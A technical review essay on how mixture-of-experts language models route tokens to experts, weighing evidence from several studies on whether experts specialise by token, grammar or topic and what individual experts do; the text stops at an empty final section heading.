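A mixture-of-experts model is already divided into groups of neurons, called experts, but researchers still have to find out what the router sends to each one. The router could sort by token, sending every equals sign to the same expert. It could also sort by grammar, with verbs going to one expert and nouns to another, or by topic, with separate experts for law and chemistry. Studies since 2017 have found signs of all three, partly because they measured different things. Nearly all counted which tokens reach which experts. These counts are evidence about what an expert responds to, but not about whether removing it would harm only one ability or whether it could work alone.

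### A few experts as examples

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced the modern form of the mixture-of-experts layer in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017). One of their models translated English into French and had 2,048 experts in its encoder, the part that reads the English sentence. To see what an expert received, they took a batch of training text, ranked the tokens by the weight the router gave to that expert, and printed the words around the top ten or so. One expert's list included "researchers", "innovation" and "scientist". Another's included "rapidly", "swiftly" and "quick". A third expert's list contained only the word "a", in phrases such as "plays a critical" and "assume a leadership".

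They concluded that experts become highly specialized by syntax, meaning or both. The third list is the most informative because "a" is one of the most common words in English, and the router gave this expert its highest weights for one particular use of it. The surrounding words must therefore have influenced those weights.

However, Shazeer and colleagues published lists for only three of the 2,048 experts, each showing the ten tokens with the highest weights. The model sent each token to four experts and forced all experts to take equal numbers of tokens, so each expert handled about 0.2 per cent of them. In a large batch, that could be hundreds of tokens, and the lists don't show what the rest were like.

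In their work on ST-MoE (2022), Barret Zoph and colleagues examined a transformer with an encoder and a decoder, which writes the output. According to Antoine, Béchet and Langlais (2024), in *Part-Of-Speech Sensitivity of Routers in Mixture of Experts Models*, Zoph's team found experts that specialized in syntactic features in the encoder but no specialization in the decoder. Later measurements showed a good deal of specialization in decoder-only models, which include most current language models, although the ST-MoE result would suggest little.

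### Shares of text collections

When Albert Jiang and colleagues released Mixtral (2024), a language model with eight experts per layer, they counted the tokens sent to each expert. The text came from the Pile, a public collection divided by source, including ArXiv for scientific papers, PubMed for medical papers and GitHub for code. If experts followed topics, an expert for medicine would get most of its tokens from PubMed. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that each expert's share of tokens varied little between sources, and that Jiang and colleagues concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic.

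Mixtral may be an unusual case, though. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) suggest in *OpenMoE* that its developers probably made the experts by copying the feed-forward layers of a trained dense model, then continued training. Experts that start as copies of each other may stay similar. The suggestion rests on a social media post, and Mixtral's developers hadn't confirmed that they built the model this way.

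Lasy and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b, a newer model with 32 experts per layer, of which each token uses four. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through it. For each expert $E_i$ and each part $u$, they computed

$$\frac{p(u \mid E_i)}{p(u)}$$

which is the share of the expert's tokens that come from that part, divided by the part's share of all tokens. A ratio of 1 means that the expert receives that kind of text exactly as often as it occurs. If PubMed makes up 5 per cent of the tokens but 10 per cent of an expert's, the ratio is 2.

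In an early, a middle and a late layer, the ratios clustered tightly around 1, so most experts received close to a proportional share of tokens from most parts. A few experts did receive far more than their share of GitHub or ArXiv text. Strong specialization would have produced much more uneven ratios. For example, if the 16 parts were equally large, each sent all its tokens to only four experts, and the load were balanced, every expert would serve two parts, with a ratio of 8 for each and 0 for the other 14.

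The replication makes it unlikely that Mixtral's result came only from its unusual training. It also rules out experts that mostly serve a single source. It is weaker evidence about topics, because the sources are not topics. Genetics appears in PubMed, in encyclopedia articles and on web pages, so an expert for genetics might be used only slightly more than average in each. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant divisions might not match the Pile's sources, but argue that for many plausible sets of topics at least some experts should still correspond to a source.

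### The same token, the same expert

The strongest claim for routing by token comes from OpenMoE, a family of open models that Xue and colleagues trained from scratch. The version they analysed most has 32 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses two of them per token, alongside a feed-forward network that every token passes through. They compared routing across several ways of dividing text:

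| Division of the text | Routing |
|---|---|
| Source, such as books, code or web pages | Nearly even, with slight exceptions |
| Four programming languages | Nearly even |
| Twelve natural languages | Clear differences |
| Type of chat task | Some differences, mainly for mathematics |
| Position in the text | Some differences, with neighbouring positions using similar experts |
| Individual token | Each token shown went mostly to a few experts |

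The last result held even though the tokens appeared in very different contexts. The token "ed" can end "preferred" or "led", and "an" can be a word or the start of "another", but most occurrences of each were routed to a few experts. Xue and colleagues called this context-independent specialization. They also found that similar tokens tended to share experts. "Can", "will" and "would" were among the top tokens of one expert, and "have", "has" and "had" were among those of another.

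They then looked for the same pattern in two other models. It was clear in DeepSeek-MoE, which its developers trained from scratch, but not in Mixtral. This fits the idea that Mixtral's experts began as copies.

#### When the routes settle

Xue and colleagues also compared versions of OpenMoE saved at different points in training. The experts for "ed" and "an" were almost the same in all of them, even though the researchers had greatly reduced the share of code in the training data and changed the training objective during training. They infer that the router learns its assignments around the first steps of training. After that, sending a token to an unfamiliar expert would raise the loss, so training returns the token to its usual expert. However, the released versions are 200 billion tokens apart. Comparing them can show that routing settles early in a run of over a trillion tokens, but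 not that it settles in the first steps.

In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed three families of open models, including OpenMoE, through training. The ranking of experts by their importance for a kind of text changed relatively little between neighbouring versions, while the ranking of individual neurons kept changing. An expert may therefore keep receiving similar tokens while what it does with them is still developing.

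Fixed routes led OpenMoE to drop some tokens. To keep the workload even, each expert could process only a limited number of tokens, and the layer dropped any excess. A text with many line breaks soon fills the expert that handles them, and the layer then drops later tokens bound for that expert. The model dropped few tokens on ordinary training text, but it dropped a large proportion of the later tokens on instructions and multilingual text, which differ from the training data. Fine-tuning on conversations hardly helped.

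### Parts of speech

Antoine and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of how routing relates to grammar across models. They ran 5,000 English sentences (about 116,000 tokens) through six mixture-of-experts models and labelled each token with the part of speech of its word. For each part of speech, they ranked the experts in each layer by how many of its tokens each expert handled. They then recorded the share of those tokens that went to the top k experts, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token.

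They also trained a small classifier to guess a token's part of speech from its route alone, the list of experts it used in every layer. The table gives both results, with the shares averaged over layers and 13 parts of speech.

| Model | Experts per token | Share going to top experts | Share if spread evenly | Accuracy of guesses from the route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 4 of 16 | 51.9% | 25.0% | 86% |
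| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 50.2% | 25.0% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2 of 16 | 48.5% | 12.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 6 of 64 | 43.6% | 9.4% | 80% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 of 60 | 38.9% | 6.7% | 82% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 48.8% | 12.5% | 75% |

The top experts handled two to six times as much as they would under an even spread. Concentration was strongest for symbols and punctuation. In one layer of Phi-3.5-MoE, two of the 16 experts handled 85 per cent of the punctuation. In the layer where nouns were most concentrated, two experts handled about 61 per cent of them.

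These shares alone don't prove specialization, because some experts may receive more tokens of every kind. If two of Mixtral's eight experts took half of all tokens regardless of grammar, the score would be 50 per cent for every part of speech. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, avoids this by comparing the mix of parts of speech that each expert receives with the mix in the whole text. It is 0 when the two mixes are the same. It averaged 0.21 for DBRX and 0.23 for Mixtral, and between 0.53 and 0.73 for the other four. So experts do receive different mixes, and Mixtral is again one of the least specialized models.

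The accuracy of the classifiers is harder to interpret. Antoine and colleagues conclude that routers capture syntactic information, but they report that guessing each word's most common part of speech would be right 91 per cent of the time, more often than any of the classifiers. They also split their data token by token, so the same words occur in both the training and test sets. Even if routing depended only on the token and not on its grammatical role, a classifier could learn that one route belongs to "the" and another to "company", and label both words' parts of speech correctly without any information about the sentence.

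A better test would use words with more than one role, such as "book" in "read a book" and "book a flight", and check whether the route changes with the role. Without that test, the results show that tokens with the same part of speech tend to share experts, but not that the router uses grammar beyond what can be inferred from the token alone. In three of the models, the early layers contributed more to the guesses than the late ones. One would also expect this if much of the signal came from the token, since the hidden state depends most directly on the token in the early layers.

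### What a heat map of subjects measures

Other researchers have found larger differences between domains. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) cites the reports on OLMoE (2024) and DeepSeek-V3 (2024), which both show that texts from different domains activate markedly different sets of experts. Developers make such comparisons partly because, if every domain used the same experts equally, the experts might have become duplicates, which would waste much of the model's capacity.

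Researchers usually show these differences with a heat map, a grid of experts and domains in which a darker cell means that more of a domain's tokens go to that expert. A dark cell may reflect only the domain's vocabulary, rather than an expert that handles its subject.

A router that assigns tokens only by their identity can appear to sort them by topic. Suppose it sends all equals signs and line breaks to expert A, and no other tokens. If those tokens make up 15 per cent of computer code and 3 per cent of novels, expert A handles five times as large a share of the code and looks like a programming expert in a heat map. But the router sends line breaks to A in novels as well as in code, so the topic has no effect on the route.

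In OpenMoE, one expert received more code and mathematics than the others, which looked like specialization in technical subjects. Xue and colleagues then found that its most frequent tokens included "=", "and" and the line break, which are more common in code and mathematics.

#### Languages

Vocabulary is an even greater problem in comparisons between languages. In translations of the same talks, Xue and colleagues found clear differences in routing between 12 languages, so the subject can't explain the differences. But different languages mostly use different tokens in OpenMoE's 256,000-token vocabulary, so a router that followed tokens alone would also separate most of the languages.

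However, token identity may not explain everything. The model used the same expert heavily for both Japanese and Korean text, although the two languages are usually written in different scripts. Their similar grammar is one possible reason. Another is that both languages were rare in the training data, so training may have done little to separate them.

Later work suggests that language-specific experts are useful. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026, one led by Yuxin Chen and one by Lucas Bandarkar, that used routing patterns to find such experts and improve performance in languages with little training data. Lasy and colleagues accept that routers select some experts especially often for particular languages, but object that these experts also have other functions. A router may often select an expert for Spanish text, for example, but Spanish may be only a small part of what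 that expert processes across a wider range of text.

#### Controlling for vocabulary

One way to separate subject from vocabulary is to compare domains only on tokens that occur in all of them. Zhou and colleagues did this in a study of six models, two of them Qwen models released in 2026. They used nine sets of documents: chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese text, each in free-text and multiple-choice formats, and code. For each set, they scored each neuron inside the experts by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the weight the router gave its expert.

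Among the top 6.25 per cent of neurons, two samples from the same set of documents shared 58 to 74 per cent, depending on the model, while samples from different sets shared 15 to 24 per cent. Restricting the comparison to tokens common to all domains left most of this gap. These common tokens accounted for part of the overlap between domains, as expected if routing depends partly on the token.

This control is the best evidence that the differences between domains go beyond vocabulary, but it applies to sets of neurons, not directly to the router's choice of experts. Zhou and colleagues tested routing separately, without this control. They identified the experts in which neurons important only for one domain were unusually common, then measured routing on new documents. In every model, those experts received a larger share of their own domain's tokens than of other domains' tokens. The difference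 was 26 percentage points in Qwen3-30B-A3B, 13.5 in OLMoE and 3.7 in Qwen1.5-MoE. Because the documents were new, the difference isn't an accident of how the researchers chose the experts.

These domains differ in format as well as subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with free text of the same kind, the important neurons overlapped by 35 per cent on average, compared with 61 to 67 per cent within one format. A difference between "medicine" and "code" may therefore partly be a difference between exam questions and programs.

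*MoE Routing Testbed (2026)* handles shared tokens differently. Its training data consists of encyclopedia articles in languages with different scripts, so most tokens reveal their domain, but digits, punctuation and names can appear in any of them. The researchers trained a classifier to identify a token's language, which it did correctly 79 per cent of the time, and used its output to separate domain-specific tokens from generic ones. The ideal router used for comparison had to send only the domain-specific tokens to their own domain's experts, so a comma would not count as Greek or Arabic. Because each domain has its own vocabulary by design, the data can show how well a router separates domains but not whether it does so by subject or by token.

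Near-proportional routing across the Pile is compatible with clear differences between medicine, code and Chinese, because many experts can receive somewhat more of one domain without any of them being dedicated to it. Wang and colleagues describe several studies in which a small core of experts did most of the processing in every domain, while the use of some other experts varied with the domain. A heat map of these less-used experts would suggest specialization even though a count over all tokens would suggest very little.

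### The same words in different contexts

Keeping the token constant and changing its context removes the effect of vocabulary more directly. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the word "apple" in an everyday context and in a programming context. The word went to largely the same experts both times in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found a similar pattern for a six-token sentence in an everyday and a medical context.

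This contradicts the claim that context hardly matters. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenMoE's routes were so rigid because its developers hadn't trained it enough. That is possible, but Xue and colleagues saw the same rigidity in DeepSeek-MoE, so undertraining would have to explain that model's routes too. The new test also used only one word and one sentence.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different measurements. Suppose a model uses two of 32 experts per token. The token "apple" always goes to expert 1, and its second expert is one of ten, depending on context. Over many texts, expert 1 gets half of the assignments for "apple" and each of the ten gets 5 per cent. A chart of these shares makes the token look tied to one expert. But between two contexts, half of the token's experts will usually differ.

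Results from Lasy and colleagues help show how much the token determines routing. They tried to predict which experts gpt-oss-20b would select, using either the token alone, the token and the one before it, or features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from the hidden state, which contains information about the context. The table gives an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted selections that were right with the share of actual selections that were predicted. Predicting that every expert is always selected would score about 0.22.

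| Prediction based on | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Token and previous token | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Features of the hidden state | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

In layer 4, knowing two tokens is nearly as good as knowing the features of the hidden state. By layer 12, the features are about twice as good. The features probably score low in layer 16 because the autoencoder reconstructs that layer poorly. A simpler method that uses the most active numbers in the hidden state scores 0.56 there. These results support the "apple" test with far more data, but the token's influence doesn't fall steadily with depth. It is slightly greater in layer 20 than in layer 12.

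Models also differ in how much their routing depends on context. In the eleventh of OLMoE's 16 layers, the token alone scores 0.56 and the hidden state's features score 0.74, so the token still determines much of the route deep in the model. Context-independent routing is strongest in early layers and in some models, and much weaker in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b.

#### Style and subject

The context that affects routing includes more than the topic. Wang and colleagues took solutions by 60 language models to 30 competition mathematics problems and recorded which experts the solutions activated in three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that handled 80 per cent of the load. Different language models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60 per cent of these experts, roughly the same as one language model's solutions to different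 problems. Repeated solutions by one language model to the same problem shared considerably more.

So the way a solution was written affected routing about as much as which problem it solved. All the texts were about mathematics, so this doesn't show that style affects routing as much as a broad change of topic, such as from mathematics to poetry. But the result makes it less likely that experts correspond to narrower topics, such as particular areas of mathematics.

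#### Reading and writing

Routing can also change when a model finishes reading a prompt and starts writing. Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a difficult exam question and an encyclopedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. In the later layers, the two texts activated nearly the same experts, but the routing patterns diverged as the model wrote its answer to the question.

They then kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last layers, choosing those that a single handwritten paragraph used most. Doing this in up to two layers raised the prediction error on prompts by less than 10 per cent across four subjects. The error rose substantially when answers were included, so the discarded experts mattered mainly for predicting the answers.

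This behaviour may be peculiar to gpt-oss-20b, which begins its answers in a fixed format. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers prepare for that opening whatever the prompt is about. The effect weakened when they removed the chat formatting, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without step-by-step reasoning, didn't show a comparable effect. Even so, a map of experts based only on input text may not hold for text the model generates. Antoine and colleagues name the lack of generated text as a limitation of their part-of-speech results, and the same caution applies to counts over the Pile.

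## What does a single expert do?

Routing counts show which tokens reach an expert, but not what the expert does with them. Three papers from 2026 examine that question, and their conclusions seem incompatible. One describes experts that each perform a narrow operation, such as closing brackets. Another describes a few experts that do most of the processing in every subject. The third describes experts that each serve a mixture of unrelated topics. Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens each paper examines and whether it describes an expert's inputs or its outputs.

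### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues began with single neurons. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how well one can recognize a concept by reading only $k$ neurons. Their 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX (the markup language in which scientists typeset formulas), 20 features of computer code and ten simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they took these steps:

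1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them with the concept and half without. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
2. In each expert, or each feed-forward layer of a dense model, pick the $k$ neurons whose average activity differs most between the two kinds of token.
3. Train a simple classifier on those neurons and test it on a quarter of the tokens.
4. Report the best expert or layer in the whole model.

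If a single neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model has a monosemantic neuron for that concept. Across six mixture-of-experts models and six dense ones, expert neurons detected concepts better than dense neurons, and the gap was widest when only one neuron was used ($k = 1$). OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a related dense model that uses seven times as many. In models with sparser routing, neurons were closer to monosemantic, as Chaudhari and colleagues had found in toy models.

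However, the last step favours mixture-of-experts models. At $k = 1$, the dense relative has 32 layers, so it has 32 candidates for the best score. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144. Each expert also receives only part of the sample. With even routing, a Qwen expert would receive about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test. The best of 6,144 scores on 78 tokens each will be high partly by luck.

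The router can also make the test easier by sending an expert mostly tokens that have the concept. If 90 of 100 tokens have it, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 0.95. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter, but their procedure doesn't rebalance the tokens afterwards.

The advantage may still be real, but its size is uncertain. The trend with sparsity is also uncertain, because the sparser models usually have more experts to search and fewer tokens for each. Cutting the dense layers into as many random blocks as there are experts and reporting the best one would show how much the search contributes.

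### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe entire experts in words. A high router weight doesn't guarantee that an expert does much, since its output may be close to zero. They therefore measured how far expert $i$ moves the hidden state at token $x$:

$$g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$$

Here $g_i$ is the router weight and $\lVert E_i(x) \rVert_2$ is the length of the output vector. An expert with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 2 scores 0.6, while one with a weight of 0.1 and an output of length 10 scores 1.

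The researchers ran about two million tokens through each model in sequences of 32. To label an expert, they kept the 40 sequences in which it scored highest. A language model read 20 of these, along with the next tokens the expert promoted most strongly at each peak, and wrote a one-sentence label. The researchers found those tokens with the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step directly to the expert's output. A second prompt then tested the label on ten more of the top sequences and ten from other experts in the same layer.

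The researchers labelled every expert in 14 layers of three models, more than a thousand in all. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. The labelled experts include these:

| Model and layer | Typical context | What the expert promotes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Chemical word parts such as "amine" | Further word parts, to complete rare terms |
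| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | "and", as in "boots and the like" | Likely completions such as "like" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patents and legal documents | "patents", "applications", "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Formulas in LaTeX | Closing braces |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Provinces and districts of Iran | Place names and census phrases |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than specialists in a broad domain or processors of particular tokens. Their examples are more varied than this description suggests. They acknowledge that an expert for patent language is close to what most people would call a topic specialist.

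They also published five of their failures. One label described verbs of "achievement and overcoming" after words such as "can" or "to". The position was right, but the expert also responded to ordinary verbs there, such as "pull" and "call". The label produced no false positives but found only one in ten of the positive examples, for an F1 score of 0.18. Another label described common abbreviations because "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 examples, but the expert also completed words such as "jungle" and parts of file paths. In both cases, the labelling model described the most conspicuous examples and missed the rest.

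### From trigger to target

Herbst and colleagues tested whether a labelled expert affects the model's predictions by writing new prompts from the labels alone. Each prompt has a trigger word, where the expert should become active, and a target word that it should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". They chose ten experts at random from each of three OLMoE layers and wrote 20 prompts per expert. Then they ranked all the experts in the layer by how much each directly raised the target's score.

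In most cases, the labelled expert ranked first or among the top eight. Ranking in the top eight is a weak result, though, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. The other 56 contribute nothing, so any selected expert that raises the target's score at all will rank in the top eight.

On control prompts written for other experts, the router left the labelled expert unused 80 per cent of the time. Random selection of eight of the 64 experts would leave it unused 87.5 per cent of the time. The router selected experts consistently on their own prompts and at about the rate expected by chance on others, so the labels predict when it will select an expert.

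Herbst and colleagues describe this as causal evidence, but they calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts. An expert can raise the score of "room" even when the model would have predicted "room" without it.

### What goes in and what comes out

Herbst and colleagues also measured specialization without using labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into 10, 50, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. For each expert, they compared its distribution over the clusters, $P_i$, with the average distribution for the layer, $Q$:

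$$S_i = \tfrac12 D(P_i \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac12 (P_i + Q)$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The score is 0 if the expert's distribution matches the layer's average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. The researchers subtracted the score that a random sample of the same size would get. They calculated one score from the tokens the router sends to the expert and another from the tokens the expert promotes.

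Suppose a layer's tokens fall into two equal clusters and an expert processes tokens from only one of them, which gives it a score of 0.31. If we split each cluster in half, the score stays at 0.31 when the expert's tokens come equally from both halves of its cluster, but rises to 0.55 when they all come from one half. A score that rises with the number of clusters therefore indicates a narrow preference.

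In OLMoE's late layers, output scores rose steeply with the number of clusters. Herbst and colleagues infer that these experts perform precise operations rather than represent broad domains. The table gives scores for three experts they examined closely.

| Expert | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing LaTeX brackets | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
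| Role-playing games | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
| Parts of Asian and African names | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The scores don't distinguish experts that perform an operation from experts that cover a topic. The expert for role-playing games covers one subject, but its scores follow the same pattern as those of the expert that closes brackets. One reason is that the ten broad clusters don't correspond to subjects. One of them consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl", and the example of an economics cluster comes from the division into 1,000 clusters. An expert for all of economics would therefore also score low with ten clusters and higher with 1,000.

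The difference between inputs and outputs is more informative. The expert that closes brackets receives nearly the same mix of tokens as its neighbours, so the routing counts in the previous section would show little unusual about it; only its output is distinctive. The expert for names has unusual inputs but varied outputs.

The input score depends only on the current token, so an expert can have a low score even when routing depends on the subject. The expert for role-playing games, for example, mainly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", at points where a technical term from a game is likely to follow.

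### A standing committee?

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) claim that a small "standing committee" of experts dominates every layer, whatever the subject. They grouped the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, into nine domains. For each domain, they calculated every expert's average router weight and listed the highest-ranked experts, taking as many as the model uses per token.

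A committee member had to be on more than 80 per cent of these lists, which means at least eight of the nine. From the experts that qualified, the researchers removed any expert if another ranked higher on average and varied less in rank, and kept the rest.

The committees had one to five members. In the most extreme case, four of the 64 routed experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite received 70.5 per cent of the routing weight. They averaged 17.6 per cent each, about 36 times the average for experts outside the committee. This model also has two shared experts, but some routed experts still became generalists.

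| Model | Experts per token | Overlap between domains' lists | Committee's share, by layer | Gini coefficient | Gini for one token, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 0.87 | 14.5–44.0% | 0.896 | 0.875 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 0.87 | 20.4–70.5% | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.87 | 14.2–67.0% | 0.947 | 0.938 |

The overlap measure is the same one used for Han and colleagues' sets of neurons. For OLMoE, an overlap of 0.87 means that two domains typically share seven or eight of their top eight experts.

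The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all experts receive equal weight. Wang and colleagues cite its high values as evidence of a committee, although a single token that divides its weight equally among eight of 64 experts already produces a coefficient of 1 − 8/64, or 0.875. Surprisingly, the weights averaged over a whole benchmark are just as concentrated. If different questions used different experts, averaging would spread the weight and lower the coefficient, so nearly all the questions must use the same few experts.

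#### The last token

The way the researchers recorded routing could explain this. Except where they say otherwise, they used only the last token of each prompt. Multiple-choice prompts usually end with the same cue, such as "Answer:", so the researchers may have compared routing for a colon after a history question with routing for a colon after a chemistry question. The current token strongly influences routing, especially in early layers, and in every subject the model must next name one of four options.

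In OLMoE's first layer, a single expert ranks first in all nine domains and receives 21.5 per cent of the routing weight, compared with 1.6 per cent if all experts were used equally. A router that followed only the current token would produce this pattern. A load-balancing loss would discourage such a large share over ordinary text, but it has little effect on a rare position like the end of an exam question. The paper suggests that load balancing may hold models back by working against the committees of experts they naturally form, but this argument holds only if those committees also form on ordinary text.

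Wang and colleagues checked DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 1,000 web texts in ten languages, whose endings share no common cue. They again found small committees, with 12 to 66 per cent of the weight, but the members were mostly different from those for MMLU. Of the 14 layers they list, six have no members in common between the two committees, and eight have one.

That is still more than chance, since random committees of these sizes would share about one member in total. A few experts may therefore be active in both kinds of text. But many web texts end with a full stop, so the last token may often have been the same here too. Strong concentration at the last position seems to be general, but the committees depend on the data much more than "domain-invariant" suggests.

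They also depend on how many experts the model uses per token. Reducing this number in OLMoE from eight to six left only 39 per cent of the original members, and reducing it to four left 17 per cent.

#### What the committee might do

Wang and colleagues suggest that committees handle reasoning and grammar, while other experts supply subject knowledge. Their evidence is a chart of which tokens activate which committee members in at least three domains. Words such as "which", "what", "suppose" and "the" activate the same members in each domain, but chemical symbols and financial jargon are spread over many experts.

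As with the heat maps in the previous section, a router that chooses experts mainly by token would produce this result whether or not the experts perform reasoning. Chemical symbols rarely appear outside chemistry, so they are unlikely to activate the same expert in three domains.

A masking experiment tests the committees' importance more directly. The researchers set the committee's router weights to zero in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time and rescaled the other weights to compensate. The table shows the share of MMLU questions with each outcome.

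| Masked layer | Committee members | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Disabling a single expert in layer 10 removed three-quarters of the correct answers. With layer 26 masked, the model was right on only about 5 per cent of the questions it answered. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so lost knowledge alone doesn't explain the result. Masking may have damaged the model's ability to give an answer in the required form, and many of the "wrong" answers may have been malformed. This would also fit with committees appearing where the answer begins.

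The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare this with masking random experts, or other experts that the router uses equally often. Without the second comparison, the experiment can't show that committee members are special, because removing any experts that carry a third or half of a layer's weight may cause similar damage. The experiment also tests only one ability. It supports the claim that the model needs these experts for exam questions, but it doesn't show that removing them would leave other abilities intact.

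#### Super experts

*The Illusion of Specialization* builds on earlier work about individual experts that a model can't do without. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) calls these "super experts" and reports that a model has almost the same ones for English and Chinese text, mathematics problems and code. When researchers removed them from Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1, both models repeated themselves and lost the ability to reason.

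In this work, removing three ordinary experts from layer 47 of Qwen3-30B-A3B for comparison raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 8.70 to 8.71. So a model can depend heavily on a few experts and hardly at all on others, in every domain tested. But these three were all in one late layer, and experts elsewhere might matter more.

Super experts and committee members may be different experts, because the committee analysis ranks experts by router weight, which, as Herbst and colleagues point out, can be high even when the output is small. If removing an expert damages the model's abilities in general, that is also poor evidence that the expert performs reasoning, since reasoning can fail when something else it depends on is removed.

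### Many topics in one expert

Lasy and colleagues propose that each expert covers narrow topics that are largely unrelated. They call this the superposed specialization hypothesis, after the superposition of features in neurons. A language model has to cover far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert must cover several. The alternative, which they call the domain specialization hypothesis, is that an expert's topics are related and together form a subject such as medicine.

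They tested this with the features that sparse autoencoders extract from hidden states. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted its selection and had a language model describe each feature in words. They then sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert covered a single topic, its 20 features would all fall into one cluster. With random features and equal clusters, the expected number of clusters would be

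$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

because each cluster has a chance of $(49/50)^{20}$, or about 67 per cent, of receiving none of the 20 features. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but far from a single topic.

The "single topic" standard is stricter than necessary. Each token in gpt-oss-20b uses four of 32 experts, so an average expert receives an eighth of all tokens. If the 50 clusters were equally common in text, an expert would need about six of them to fill that share, even if it covered one coherent subject. The average of 11 is well above six, so the result is still evidence against broad subject specialists, but weaker evidence than a comparison with one cluster suggests.

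The figure for chance may also be too high. Clusters of text descriptions are rarely equal in size, and random features fall into fewer clusters when the sizes are uneven. If five clusters held half of the features, for example, the expected number of clusters would be about 13.4.

One expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b responds to words for bruises and other injuries, to code and mathematical notation, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components such as diodes. Another expert responds both to instructions for the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

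As further evidence, Lasy and colleagues repeated their routing predictions from the previous section with fewer active features per token. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, the F1 score was 0.28 with one feature, 0.69 with 16, and 0.79 with all 128. This shows that routing depends on many features, but those features may still be related, since many features can describe one topic in detail.

#### How RouterInterp describes an expert

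RouterInterp, the method introduced by Lasy and colleagues, uses these features to explain when the router selects an expert:

1. For a given token, calculate the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it must beat to be selected.
2. Estimate how much each active feature adds to the margin. If the margin is 0.3 and a feature contributes 0.5, the expert would have lost its place without that feature.
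3. Average the positive contributions separately over tokens that reach the expert and tokens that don't, and rank the features by the difference. Keep the top 45, but assign no feature to more than one expert.
4. For each feature, show a language model passages where the feature is active and the expert is selected, and others where the feature is active but the expert isn't. The model writes one description that covers all the groups.

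Another language model then receives the description and 100 passages, and judges which passages match the description. Fifteen of the passages contain tokens that the expert processed. The average F1 score was 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. Listing the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34.

RouterInterp is the best of the methods compared, but it leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version, its descriptions for gpt-oss-20b found 64 per cent of the relevant passages, and on average more than half of the passages they selected were wrong. The descriptions are also long, and increasing the number of features from 25 to 45 added about 90 tokens to a description but only 0.03 to the score. To check the automatic judge, people rated 150 of the passages. They agreed with the judge 86 per cent of the time and with each other 81 per cent.

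### Why the label scores differ so much

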